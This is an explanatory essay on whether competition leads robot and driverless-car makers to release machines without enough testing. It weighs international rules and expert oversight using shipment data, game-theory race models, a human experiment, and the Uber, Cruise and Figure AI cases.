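# International law and expert oversight for companies that release robots without enough testing

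## The robots, their makers and the proposed remedy

Robots that operate among people under the control of artificial intelligence (AI) include self-driving cars, humanoid robots, and four-legged or wheeled robots that carry goods, patrol sites or guide visitors. Some people argue that competition between the multinational companies that make these robots leads to premature release, in which a company sells or deploys a robot before it has evidence that the risk is acceptable for the intended use. They propose binding international rules, with expert committees to check that companies comply.

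### The machines and who makes them

A driverless car uses an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run them in China. Makers of four-legged robots include Unitree in China and Boston Dynamics, an American company owned by South Korea's Hyundai. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two legs, and must keep balancing to stay upright.

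Humanoids are the newest of these products, and sales are growing very fast from a small base. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Another firm, Omdia, estimated that about 13,000 shipped in all of 2025, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports other estimates for that year of up to 18,000.

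Humanoid robot shipments are clearly rising, but the estimates differ too much to support an argument that depends on the exact total. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 machines, while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) cites nearly 25,000 from IDC and 36,000 from Frost & Sullivan. Estimates for Unitree alone range from about 5,900 to over 7,000. Part of the spread may come from what each firm counts as a humanoid, since Counterpoint's survey includes Galbot, whose S1 model has two arms on a wheeled base.

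All the trackers agree that China dominates. Estimates of its share in the first half of 2026 run from 78% (IDC) to more than 97% (TechNode). The table below compares Counterpoint's shipment figures for the five largest makers in that period with what Interesting Engineering could establish about their Western rivals.

| Maker | Country | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Agibot | China | about 9,700 shipped, January to June 2026 |
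| Unitree | China | more than 7,000 shipped, same period |
| Galbot | China | more than 1,100 shipped, same period |
| UBTECH | China | about 1,000 shipped, same period |
| Leju Robotics | China | 650 shipped, same period |
| Figure AI | United States | about 350 of its latest model built by April 2026 |
| Agility Robotics | United States | between 40 and 150 in service |
| Tesla | United States | none verified from its new production line by July 2026 |
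| 1X Technologies | United States and Norway | factory for about 10,000 a year; deliveries unverified |

Many smaller firms also make humanoids. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency warned of a bubble, pointing to more than 150 companies with very similar humanoids (Fortune, *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena*, 2025). China exported robots worth 11.32 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to customs data in a notice from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), though that sum covers robots of many kinds.

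Humanoid robots are also moving from laboratories into public places. Universities and research institutions bought 70 to 74% of the humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025, according to the company's prospectus, which Interesting Engineering treats as the best-documented figure in the industry. By the third quarter of 2026, most of the growth worldwide came from parks, shops and other public places. IT之家 reports that Agibot's deployment at the Chimelong theme parks alone should reach about 1,000 robots by the end of the year, and that round-the-clock work in shops exposes reliability problems that laboratory benchmarks miss. A robot that is acceptable among engineers who know its faults may not be acceptable among children at a theme park, so the evidence a maker needs before release depends on where the robot will be used.

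Prices of humanoid robots have fallen far enough for small businesses and some households to buy one. Atharv Kolhar's *We know how to build smarter robots* (2026) cites a humanoid on sale for $14,000. Frost & Sullivan estimates 36,000 machines and $540 million in revenue for the first half of 2026, or about $15,000 per machine. Larger industrial models cost much more. Interesting Engineering cites an estimate by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that a humanoid typically costs roughly $200,000.

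### Three meanings of "untested"

People who say that companies sell untested robots can mean different things. The plainest meaning is that nobody has tested the machine at all, or at least not for the hazard in question, such as a fall onto a child. This is unlikely to be true of a complete robot from a leading maker. Kolhar himself is a test engineer at Figure AI, where he builds equipment for testing the robot's electronics and software (he stresses that his views are not his employer's).

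More often the complaint is that only the maker has tested the robot. Kolhar makes this complaint about the $14,000 humanoid, which can exert physical force and make its own decisions but has no safety certification and has not been checked against a standard test. The buyer has no way to tell how much testing the maker did.

A robot can also pass an official test that engineers wrote for a different kind of machine. Many industrial robots work behind barriers, and long-standing standards for them reflect that. Humanoids are meant to work close to people, often without barriers. An international standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, but Kolhar observes that it predates the large AI models that now control some robots. A certificate under such a standard is evidence about the hazards the standard was written to address, but only weakly about others.

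China has begun to write rules specifically for humanoid robots. In February 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a national system of standards for them that covers emergency stops, limits on force and a safe state for when something fails (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The committee that developed it has more than 120 researchers, executives and policymakers, and its deputy directors include a co-founder of Agibot and the founder of Unitree. The proposal calls for a supervisory committee of experts who are independent of the companies, so this committee would not qualify, though its expertise is useful.

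These complaints need different remedies. A legal duty to test would address companies' failure to test their robots, and outside inspectors would remove the need to rely on the maker's word. But if no suitable test exists, inspectors would only confirm that the robot meets the wrong requirements, so somebody has to develop the right ones first.

### The proposal as a chain of four claims

The case for international rules and expert oversight rests on four claims:

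1. Competition leads companies to shorten testing.
2. Short testing causes harm.
3. Rules in one country cannot stop it.
4. International rules with an expert committee can.

Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. A company may cut tests under pressure from rivals and still sell a safe robot, because the dropped tests repeated earlier ones or the machine can do little damage. Robotics & Automation News contrasts a slow household companion of 10 kilograms with an industrial humanoid that lifts 50 kilograms and runs at 15 kilometres an hour, and a skipped test matters more for the second. A company with no competitors may also test too little, either to save money or because it does not understand the hazard. An injury after a hurried launch is therefore not by itself evidence that competition caused the hurry.

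Even if competition leads to harm, a single country is not necessarily powerless. A country with a large market can set conditions that foreign makers will meet rather than lose their customers. Humanoid production is also so concentrated in China that the Chinese government alone could regulate most of the world's supply at the factory, if it applied its rules to exports. It may not want to, as the Communist Party has named the industry one of six new drivers of economic growth. If national rules fail, international ones may fail too, because the states that matter may refuse to join or the committee may never get the evidence it needs.

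The proposal depends on some of these claims more than others. If the claim about competition is false but short testing still injures people, there would still be a good case for rules on testing, though it would need a different explanation of why companies need them. Without the last claim, the proposal identifies a problem but offers no remedy.

### Some legal terms

A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and it normally reaches companies only through national law. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out gases that damage the ozone layer, and refrigerator makers changed their coolants because national laws then required it. A binding rule is a legal requirement, unlike a guideline or a pledge. Carmakers in most countries must fit seat belts, but no law requires them to earn five stars in a consumer crash test.

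Market access is legal permission to sell or operate a product in a given country. A medicine sold in French pharmacies, for example, cannot go on sale in Japan until the Japanese authorities approve it. States grant such access in different ways. Under type approval, a government authority must approve a product model before anyone may sell it. A European carmaker submits a new model once and can then sell thousands of cars of that design. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and authorities check afterwards, if at all. The maker of an ordinary electric kettle, for example, puts the CE mark on it for the European market without asking an authority first.

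Under self-certification, a maker can lawfully release a robot that only it has tested, while type approval requires it to show its evidence to someone else first. Neither process helps if the standard it applies is suited to a different kind of machine.

### Where the idea came from

An early official version of this remedy is the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. The Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes European Union laws, to consider a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. Regulators and outside experts would staff the agency, which would monitor the uses of robots, identify good practice and recommend new rules, and might keep a register of advanced robots. The resolution gives it no power to inspect a company, order a test or keep a product off the market. The closest equivalent to a committee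 with the power to refuse is in the annex, in a model licence under which designers are asked to obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before they test a robot in a real environment. This provision covers research rather than sales, and the accompanying code of conduct for engineers is voluntary.

The Parliament had already called for several other parts of the proposal. It wanted robots to reach the market only "after appropriate safety evaluations", called testing in real-life conditions essential, and encouraged states to set standards under the auspices of the United Nations. It singled out the car industry as most urgently in need of European and global rules. On competition, it worried that differing national rules would hold European industry back, so it wanted testing, certification and market approval in one member state to suffice for the whole Union. This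 is nearly the reverse of the worry that competition shortens testing, which the Parliament did not raise.

The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but it had to give reasons if it refused (EU Reporter, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, 2017). In May 2017 the Commission replied that it saw no need for an agency and proposed a high-level advisory body instead, according to an article in the National Law Review.

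The idea of an international inspectorate comes mostly from debates about AI without a body. In 2021 the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued in *We, the Robots?* that no state can regulate AI alone, and he discussed a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The main obstacle, he noted, is that the two leading states, the United States and China, are among the wariest of international constraints. A post by three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, brought the comparison with nuclear inspection to a much wider public. In *Governance of superintelligence*, which Quartz dates to 22 May 2023, they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". Inspectors from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The authority the founders proposed would inspect AI systems, require audits,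 test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution had left out those powers. OpenAI's post is concerned with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and would apply them only to projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. A $14,000 humanoid might fall well below it. The proposal for robots would apply the powers in OpenAI's post to the subject of the Parliament's resolution. Later draft treaties for AI companies mostly follow OpenAI's approach. Driverless vehicles got their own rules in the UN regulations of June 2026.

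## How competition could shorten testing

A company that tests a robot for six more months gives its rivals that time to sell theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, warns that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such races a "risk amplifier" because pressure to release early makes many kinds of danger more likely. The pressure on a company depends on how many sales it would lose by delaying and how much an accident would cost it.

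### Two makers and one market

Suppose two companies make similar household robots for a market worth 100 in any currency. Each decides whether to test its next model fully or run a short programme and launch early, without knowing what the other will do. If both make the same choice, they launch together and each takes 50. If only one runs the short programme, it launches first and takes 80, leaving 20 for its rival. Short testing carries a 20% chance of an accident that costs the maker 60 in compensation, repairs and lost sales, so the expected cost is 12. Full testing carries no such risk.

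| A company's earnings | If its rival tests fully | If its rival cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| Full testing | 50 | 20 |
| Short testing | 68 (80 minus 12) | 38 (50 minus 12) |

Short testing earns more in both columns, so a company that only wants to maximise its earnings will choose it whatever it expects its rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, and each earns 38, although each would have earned 50 if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without carelessness, since both companies know about the accident risk and accept it. The expected cost of an accident is 12, which is less than the 30 in sales that a company gains through short testing if its rival tests fully, or avoids losing if its rival also chooses short testing.

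Full testing becomes the better choice if the expected cost of an accident rises above 30. At 40, for instance, a company that cut its tests alone would earn 80 minus 40, or 40, which is less than the 50 it could earn by testing fully. If its rival cut tests too, it would earn 10 by cutting tests and 20 by testing fully. Each company would therefore earn more by testing fully whatever its rival did, and neither would need a treaty or a promise to do so. With a 20% chance of an accident, the expected cost passes 30 when each accident costs the maker more than 150. A fine for cutting tests would also add to the expected cost if inspectors were likely to detect the cuts.

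The company may pay for much less harm than it causes. Suppose the accident injures a visitor and causes 200 in total damage, of which the company pays only 60. The expected damage is 40, and the company would test fully if it had to pay for all of it, but it expects to pay only 12. Economists use the term "negative externality" for harm to outsiders that the company does not pay for.

Now suppose the companies are based in different countries and only one country requires full testing. The company there must test fully, but its rival still earns more with short testing, so the first company earns 20 and its rival 68. Without the law, each would have earned 38. The law does some good, since a fifth of sales now come from fully tested robots, up from none. But the company that obeys the law earns 18 less while its rival earns 30 more, so the first company has a strong reason to lobby against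 the law or move abroad. If the same law bound both companies, each would earn 50, which is 12 more than with no law. A company can therefore sincerely ask for rules that cover its whole industry and still oppose rules that apply only to itself.

This is the reasoning behind the claim that one country's rules cannot stop short testing. The reasoning fails if the law covers every robot sold in that country, wherever the maker is based, because both companies are then back at 50 in that market.

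### Racing to the precipice

The example has only two companies and a fixed accident risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which any number of teams compete and choose how much risk to take. The teams are racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world, though the three write that the model can apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

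Each team has a capability, which the model draws at random between zero and a maximum called μ (mu). The team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works instead of causing a disaster. At a level of 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30%.

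Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions improves a team's score by only 1, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking risks if μ, the range of skill among the teams, is small. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race.

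Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. (In the two-maker example, short testing by both companies is a Nash equilibrium.) The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n equal teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the lower safety only adds danger. Gain and loss balance when s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives

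s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so it grows with the number of teams and with enmity, and shrinks as skill becomes more important.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, since they have little hope of winning otherwise. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e (up to a maximum of 1). The strongest team therefore takes more risk when a rival is close behind. The table shows the risk of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

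| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk here, and more teams or more information usually do too. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

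The model fits the robot industry only in part. Its race ends when one team finishes, whereas robot makers sell side by side and keep releasing new robots. Every team in the model also loses everything in a disaster, while an injury from one company's robot would normally leave its rivals in business. The result about close rivals applies more easily. In China's crowded humanoid industry, for example, few companies can be far enough ahead to take extra time for testing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing an industry among more firms also shifts its resources toward speed.

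A danger that all companies share can also make them slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety research advances at a slower, steady pace. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that chance is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type the paper mainly studies, where firms react to the current state of the race. If it is high, a firm that gets too far ahead of safety research does best to pause until the research or its rival catches up. If it is intermediate, either pattern can occur, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

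Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time. This seems to contradict the finding that information is dangerous, but the two models differ in timing. Teams in the older model choose their precautions once and cannot react, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and respond, so one that sees a rival speed up can react before it has fallen far behind. Companies that release new robots every year are closer to this second model.

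For ordinary robots, though, the shared risk is probably small. If a humanoid falls on a child, its maker pays. Other makers suffer only if customers lose confidence in all humanoids or governments restrict them all. Companies that feared such a reaction would have some reason to hold back, but a few injuries would not threaten to end everyone's profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a low shared risk leads to racing.

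### When safety pays

In many industries, companies compete hard and still test their products. Drug companies, for example, gain from launching early but have not cut safety to the minimum. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug companies bear much of the cost of an unsafe product. They expect competition to weaken safety in AI because these pressures seem weaker there. On this view, competition shortens testing only where a company can expect to escape most of the cost of an accident.

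Askell and colleagues list the conditions under which profit alone would make a company careful. Buyers must be able to tell how safe a product is, so that they pay less for a dangerous one or avoid it. The company must know the risk itself. It must also expect to be in business long enough for a damaged reputation to hurt it, and it must pay for harm to people who are not its customers. In the two-maker example, each of these conditions would raise the expected cost of short testing from 12 towards 30 or reduce the sales gained by launching early.

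Askell and colleagues doubt that the conditions that normally push companies to make safe products hold for AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex system, and its maker may overestimate how safe it is. Regulators may not understand the technology, and companies can move to another country. Some of the harm also falls on people who didn't buy the system, as it can with ordinary machines. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the fault could have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars.

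Not all of these doubts apply equally to robots. Buyers of a cheap humanoid can't judge its safety either, and it could knock over a theme park visitor who had no say in buying it. But a court can usually establish which robot injured someone and who made it. Tracing the cause is much harder for the diffuse harms that Askell and colleagues also discuss, such as a general loss of trust in online information. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, should therefore work better for robots than for much AI without a body.

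A small company is a harder case, because it cannot pay more than it owns. If an accident does damage worth 200 and the company's assets are worth 60, the company will go bankrupt and at least 140 will go unpaid. Askell and colleagues make this point about catastrophes, but an ordinary injury claim may be enough to bankrupt a start-up. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer charged more for a robot with poor test results.

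Being first may also be worth less than the race models assume. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for the rules to settle. Askell and colleagues cite studies which conclude that these advantages often outweigh the advantages of being first. They say their own analysis covers pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The two-maker example depends heavily on the same assumption. Suppose a company that launched early alone won only 60 of the market and left its rival 40, with the accident cost still at 12. Against a careful rival, a company would earn 48 with short testing and 50 with full testing. Against a hasty rival, it would earn 38 with short testing and 40 with full testing, so neither company would cut its tests.

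What companies expect of each other matters as well. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make a company more likely to act responsibly:

- It is confident that its rivals will do the same.
- It gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- It loses little if it turns out to be the only careful one.
- It gains little by cheating on careful rivals.
- It loses a lot if everyone cheats.

Even a company that was certain its rival would test fully would earn 18 more by cutting its own tests. But real companies compete repeatedly. Suppose the two makers launch a new model every year, and each tests fully only for as long as the other does. A company that cuts its tests gains 18 in the first year (68 instead of 50) and then loses 12 in every later year (38 instead of 50). Cutting tests is therefore unprofitable overall if the company values a dollar next year at more than 60 cents today. An established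 manufacturer probably would, while a start-up that needs to impress investors this year might not. The arrangement also fails if neither company can see how the other tests.

Industries have tried to build such expectations into formal schemes. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that can impose sanctions. If so, voluntary cooperation between robot makers would work best if a regulator could also impose sanctions.

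Economic theory also describes markets where competition makes firms more careful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that use the same AI model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot, and pay when it gives harmful answers. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Each firm therefore spends more on safety than it would if they all acted together to maximise the industry's profits. With two firms whose products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), his formulas make each firm's gain from safer operation a third larger than the gain that would count if they acted together.

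The result has limits that matter for robots. More competitors also mean lower profits for each, and in the same formulas, going from two firms to five reduces the gain from safety by about a third, so total safety spending can fall. The company that supplies the AI model may spend too little because it does not receive the full value of its work. The same problem could arise when a robot maker buys its control software from another company. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic accidents and compares spending with the level that is best for the industry's profits, which may be far below the level that is best for the people a robot could injure.

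In Tsoy's model, firms choose how much to spend on safety and how much to sell, rather than racing to launch first, so a careful firm loses no time. This explains most of the disagreement with the race models. Competition can encourage testing when companies compete on cost and pay for their own accidents, but it can discourage testing when buyers reward an early launch and somebody else pays for the accidents. Robot makers probably face a mixture of these conditions. For example, a hospital that buys forty robots after a long trial will reward different things from a shop that wants a new robot before neighbouring shops have one.

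### An experiment with people

Theory can show what a company would do if it calculated correctly. To see how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play companies in a technology race, each against one other participant. Of these, 340 completed the study, and the main statistical analysis covers 338.

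In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

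Unsafe development created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but about 56% of choices were unsafe in both groups. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the group with a 10% maximum risk later, after seeing that people behaved differently than they had expected from their original model. In that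 group, 64% of choices were unsafe, a modest but statistically significant difference.

The evidence for the race argument comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so. In one regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, so a person who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would choose it about 70% of the time. The researchers had registered a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more inclined to take risks than others. With that type of analysis, the link is weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

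The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed regression, participants who were further behind chose unsafe development more often after a round in which both players had been safe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For participants who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimate is in the opposite direction, and those who were ahead were more likely to take another risk. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal.

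The rules of the game also affected participants' choices. The table compares the two-maker example with the average earnings that Fernández Domingos and Han calculate for players who make the same choice in every round. The units differ between rows, so only values in the same row can be compared.

| | Both careful | Careless against a careful rival | Careful against a careless rival | Both careless |
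|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-maker example | 50 | 68 | 20 | 38 |
| Experiment, 10% maximum risk | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| Experiment, 60% maximum risk | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| Experiment, 90% maximum risk | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development was the better choice whatever the rival did, and two unsafe players even earned slightly more than two safe ones. Their choices could harm only themselves, and they had accepted that risk. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two strategies did best to copy the rival. Trusting the rival to be safe could therefore change a player's best choice in these versions, unlike in the two-maker example. A participant who answered an unsafe move with another may simply have understood that copying was the better strategy under the rules.

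The loser in the game faces no risk, which is odd if the players stand for companies. When the risk is 90%, Fernández Domingos and Han find that a player can do better by deliberately staying half a step behind and letting the winner take the risk. A robot maker in second place has no such protection, since its machines can injure people too.

The experiment shows that people will keep taking a risk to themselves, even a high one, when it brings speed and a prize. It also gives some support to the idea that one competitor's carelessness spreads to another. Both findings are relevant to managers, who make decisions as people do. But the researchers built in the advantage of unsafe development by giving it an extra half step, so the game can't show whether a robot maker would gain a comparable advantage by dropping a month of fall tests. That depends on engineering and customers. Companies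 also have engineers who can object, insurers, lawyers, and far more at stake than the £2 in the experiment.

The experiment also does not measure the effect of competition, because every participant had a rival and only the maximum risk differed between the groups. People might have chosen unsafe development almost as often without a rival, because it paid more in each round. To find out how much of the risk-taking came from competition, the researchers would have needed another group whose members developed the technology alone.

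## What the record shows about hurried releases

Accident investigators are good at finding the test or safeguard that a company left out, but they are less likely to establish why, and the argument about competition depends on the reason.

### Uber's test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system still under development, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates serious transport accidents in the United States but cannot make rules or impose penalties.

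The ADS should have had time to stop. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reports that its sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h), a speed at which it would cover nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had not designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision.

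Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off while the automated driving system was in control, according to ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019). Only the operator in the driver's seat could then brake, and she was looking down at her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact, according to the NTSB, when the car was roughly 17 metres away. Uber had also cut its test crews from two people to one in late 2017, so nobody else was in the car to notice.

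The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber's "ineffective safety culture" and the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The board's chairman said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority".

The board's statement of probable cause does not mention competition, although Uber had rivals. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, said in 2016 that the company's survival depended on keeping up in driverless cars, and a legal fight with Waymo over trade secrets ended a month before the crash. But a company with no rivals could also have switched off the automatic braking to stop two systems interfering with each other, or removed the second operator to save money.

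The case also complicates the demand for more testing, because Herzberg died during a test. Driving more miles on public roads with the same car and supervision would have put more people at risk. Uber needed to do more before testing there, including finding out whether a lone operator could stay alert for a whole shift.

Uber stopped its road tests for nine months and reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require a safety plan from companies before road tests and to review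 each one, according to the trade magazine ISHN. NHTSA kept such plans voluntary in the following years.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers who later analysed the data for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car.

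Any driver might have struggled to avoid the first impact. The dragging is better evidence of a gap in testing, because Cruise had chosen to make its cars pull over after some collisions and could have tested that maneuver with a dummy under the car.

Cruise's statements to the authorities damaged the company as much as the crash did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed it ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Within weeks Cruise had taken its driverless cars off American roads and recalled 950 of them to change the software, and its chief executive had resigned. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that staff had intended to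 deceive them. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and a criminal fine of $500,000 over a false one. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December, citing the cost and growing competition.

Cruise was expanding quickly at the time of the crash. In August 2023 California had allowed it and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour in San Francisco, and Cruise was also opening in other cities. But Waymo kept its permits, though it had the same regulators, drove on the same streets and competed for the same passengers. Competition alone therefore cannot explain the outcome. It may still have contributed, since in the race models, companies in different positions take different risks.

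The fines were tiny compared with the billions that General Motors had invested in Cruise. Losing its permits harmed the company much more, and a single American state imposed that penalty without any international agreement.

### The suit against Figure AI

The most detailed public account of safety practices at a humanoid maker comes from a lawsuit, which contains allegations rather than findings. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns, and that it had dismissed several of them because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

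In his lawsuit, Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks when he joined in autumn 2024. He says that in July 2025 he measured the force of the company's robot's blows at twenty times the threshold of pain and more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the steel door. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length.

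The complaint alleges that Figure then removed one safety feature for aesthetic reasons and gave up safety certification work, according to the law firm DDG's summary in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Gruendel also says that, in the month it closed the funding round, Figure "gutted" a safety plan that had helped win over investors. The company dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing a change in business direction.

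Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would disprove his claims in court (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). According to his complaint, Figure had praised his work and raised his pay by $10,000 a year only weeks before dismissing him, which is hard to reconcile with poor performance. However, in a June 2025 public statement mainly about the robot's battery, Gruendel wrote that Figure's approach to product development "consistently prioritizes the highest risks" (quoted in Kalil, *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, undated blog post).

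At the time of the November and December 2025 coverage, Gruendel had filed a complaint and Figure had answered it in the press, but no judge or jury had ruled on the facts. Kalil writes that Figure had not yet filed a response with the court.

Even a verdict may not establish whether the robots were dangerous. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, and it presumes retaliation if they are dismissed within 90 days of an internal complaint, though DDG notes that the employer can rebut this. Gruendel could therefore win even if the robots were safer than he believed, and Figure could win by proving that it dismissed him for another reason, even if they were as dangerous as he says.

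The complaint is also an imperfect example for the argument about untested robots. Figure's household model was not yet on sale to consumers in October 2025, and the people Gruendel describes as in danger were mostly employees. Gruendel tested the robot himself and alleges that managers ignored the results. A legal duty to test would not fix that unless someone outside the company saw the results and could act on them.

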